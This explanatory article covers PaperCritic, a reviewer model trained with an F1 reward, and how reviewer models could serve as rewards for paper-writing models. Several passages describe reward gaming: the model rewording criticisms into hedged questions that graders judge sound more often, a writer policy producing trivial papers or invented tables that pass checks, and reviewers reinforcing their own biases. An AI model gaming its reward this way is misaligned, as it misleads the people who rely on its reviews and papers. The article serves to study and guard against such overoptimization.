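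A model that imitates all these criticisms equally would learn from more bad ones than good ones.

To check the labels, three doctoral students independently judged 226 criticisms of seven papers. GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether a criticism met both conditions correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.624 on average, while the students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.597. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other, though the sample is small and neither correlation is high.

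GPT-5.4 may have graded GPT-5.2's criticisms too favorably, because the two models are closely related and may have similar standards for a good criticism. By the paper's percentages, about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met both conditions, compared with 12% of the human ones. Part of this gap may be real, since the researchers had told GPT-5.2 to concentrate on a paper's main contributions. Comparing how often the students agreed with GPT-5.4 on each group of criticisms would help to separate the two explanations.

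#### Precision, recall and F1

PaperCritic is a 4-billion-parameter model that first learned to write the sound and substantive criticisms, then trained with GRPO. Its reward combines two quantities. Precision is the share of its criticisms that are both sound and substantive. Recall is the share of the known good criticisms of that paper that it also raises. The reward is their F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

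Take a paper with six known good criticisms:

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criticism, which is good | 100% | 17% | 29% |
| Eight criticisms, four of them good | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| Thirty criticisms, six of them good | 20% | 100% | 33% |

A model can't earn much by raising one safe point or by complaining about everything. Ryu and colleagues showed why both halves are necessary by removing parts of the reward. These are averages over 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader:

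| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| PaperCritic without the recall reward | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| PaperCritic without the soundness reward | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| PaperCritic without the substantiveness reward | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

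Without the soundness reward, the model still covered half of the known problems but listed them among many false ones. It covered only a tenth of the known problems without the recall reward.

The best model trained with an older method, such as rewarding similarity to a reference review, reached an F1 of 23.7. PaperCritic scored far higher. Its lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. The interval for its lead over Claude Opus 5 barely excludes zero. Training on ICLR papers also raised F1 from 22.7 to 58.7 on 50 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

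More than half of PaperCritic's criticisms on the ICLR test still failed at least one of the two conditions. The human evidence for its reviews is also thin. Seven experts each compared its review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If they had chosen at random, there would have been a 23% chance of five or more preferring PaperCritic's.

GPT-5.4 chose the reference criticisms, supplied the judgments that trained the soundness reward model, and graded the results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them instead, PaperCritic scored 44.4 and the other two about 33, so PaperCritic's lead doesn't depend on having GPT-5.4 as the grader. But the reference criticisms still came from GPT-5.4's labels.

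The soundness reward model reproduced GPT-5.4's judgments only weakly, with a correlation of 0.41, but it was still useful. When Ryu and colleagues replaced it with an untrained model that had essentially no correlation with GPT-5.4, the final F1 fell from 45.1 to 19.7.

#### "Can you" in 72% of criticisms

Reinforcement learning also changed PaperCritic's style. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its criticisms before this stage and in 71.9% afterward. "But it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 41.9%. GPT-5.4 was more likely to judge a criticism sound if it contained either phrase. A request for evidence has fewer premises that can be false than a claim that the evidence is wrong. The model may have learned to ask better questions, or only to word its criticisms so that they are less likely to be judged wrong.

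Another habit, complaining about inconsistent notation, was clearly bad. These complaints rose from 0.3% to 9.5%, although GPT-5.4 judged them sound much less often than other criticisms. In one, PaperCritic told the authors to correct an equation, but its correction was identical to the original.

### Turning criticisms into a reward for writers

PaperCritic outputs a list of criticisms, with no overall score. Counting them would not work, because it writes about eight for almost any paper. A usable reward for three drafts would need several more steps:

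1. PaperCritic criticizes each draft, and the developer pools the criticisms.
2. A separate model checks every criticism against every draft, and discards those that are false or minor. Checking the whole pool stops a draft from winning merely because PaperCritic overlooked its flaw.
3. Each remaining criticism costs the draft points according to its severity, and the draft that loses the fewest points wins the pair.
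4. Before training starts, the developer tests the ranking on pairs that human experts have judged and on drafts with planted flaws.

This would fix the earlier example in which Draft A lacks the baseline needed to test its main claim and Draft B has three confusing figures. Only the missing baseline threatens a main claim, so B would win.

If the reward consists only of deductions, the policy could learn to write correct but trivial papers, because a paper that claims very little is hard to criticize. The developer would need a second reward for the value of the contribution, which is what AI reviewers judge worst.

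PaperCritic also reads only about the first 14,000 tokens of a paper, while the papers CycleResearcher learned from average 28,000. PaperCritic cannot consult other literature, and its checks treat the paper's own tables as evidence, so a plausible invented table would pass. Ryu and colleagues offer it as an assistant to human reviewers and did not use it to train a writer model.

### Safeguards for the writing loop

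A better reviewer model would still be an imperfect reward, so developers also need ways to limit the damage from its errors. Some of these have experimental support, though mostly from other tasks:

| Safeguard | Closest measured result | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping by a held-out reviewer | Goel and colleagues used a second grader to choose which version to keep | Whether people would have preferred that version to a later one |
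| Rewards from executed code | AlphaResearch set two records on problems where a program measured the result | Using such results to train a writer of full papers |
| Fresh human labels | Retraining the reward model between rounds reduced overoptimization in simulations | The same loop with real human labels on papers |
| Reviewers from different model families | Agreement among three families still let 55% of wrong answers pass in Zhou's mathematics experiment | Whether families share fewer errors about papers |
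| Dropping pairs with small score gaps | None for papers | The whole idea |

#### Small gaps

Dropping near-ties sounds sensible, since a gap of 0.1 points is probably noise. But a filter like this can make a bias stronger. The table below uses the earlier example, in which three drafts vary by 0.2 points in quality, 0.3 in favored framing and 0.5 in random noise:

| Gap between top and bottom draft | Top draft is better | Top draft has the more favored framing |
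|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 74% |
| 2.0 | 78% | 90% |

Large gaps give more accurate labels, but they reflect framing even more reliably than they reflect quality. A filter that required a gap of at least 2 points would also keep only about 6% of these pairs. Filtering would work better after a neutral rewrite of all three drafts. If the rewrite removed the framing differences completely, a 1-point gap would identify the better draft 70% of the time instead of 65%.

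#### Early stopping and human labels

Early stopping has the best support and is easy to add. After each round, the policy writes papers for the same set of held-out prompts, without best-of-N selection, and a held-out reviewer scores them. Training stops when those scores stop rising, even if the reward is still going up. The developer should use the held-out reviewer for little else, because choosing among many versions by its score turns it into another reward with its own errors to exploit.

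A small human panel can check whether the held-out reviewer is still reliable. By judging 100 pairs of current drafts, the panel could estimate how often the reviewer model agrees with people, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Training a new reviewer would take far more comparisons, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do clearly better than chance.

#### Records that the policy cannot write

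Su and colleagues' citation check is a useful template for checking experimental results. Software compared the text with a record that the reviewer model could not edit, and unsupported references became rare. A writing loop could check numbers the same way, so that a draft could not win a pairwise comparison if its tables contained a number missing from the experiment log.

This proposal would catch only some faults. A matching number can still come from a badly designed experiment or from the best of five runs. To penalize selective reporting, the checker would also have to compare the paper with any runs it left out.

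### Updating the reviewer and the policy together

Weng and colleagues proposed updating CycleReviewer along with the policy so that the reviewer keeps up as the papers change. Su and colleagues suggested that reviewer and author models could develop together by competing. Neither group has tested its proposal. Whether either would help depends on where the reviewer's new training labels come from.

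The easiest training scores to get are the reviewer's own. Suppose it scores each paper as its quality plus half a point for a confident tone. If it scores the policy's new papers and then trains on those scores, the formula that fits them best is the one it already uses, so it keeps adding the half point. Zhou's self-judging model likewise kept accepting wrong answers.

Retraining the reviewer on the old conference reviews doesn't solve this either, because those reviews don't cover the unusual papers that the policy has since learned to write, such as one with thirty shallow experiments.

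Training the reviewer and the policy against each other would add some information if the reviewer earned its reward by distinguishing the policy's papers from published ones. The policy would then learn to write papers that look published. That might remove obvious quirks, but the policy would still be rewarded for an invented table that looks exactly like a real one.

Training can correct the reviewer's preference for tone only with evidence from outside the loop that confident drafts are no better, which human scores for current drafts could provide. Given the earlier estimates of noise in human reviews and of variation in framing, a framing preference of that size would be twice its standard error in a sample of about 80 pairs of drafts, with a different person reading each draft. This assumes that researchers already suspect framing and measure it. An unsuspected bias would be harder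 to find, so the sample should include many of the reviewer's highest-scored drafts, where errors in the policy's favor are most common.

In each round, the reviewer should learn from the new labels before it chooses the winners, or the policy will train on mistakes that people have already found. Labels for invented results have to come from experiment logs or from rerunning the code, not from a panel that reads only the text.
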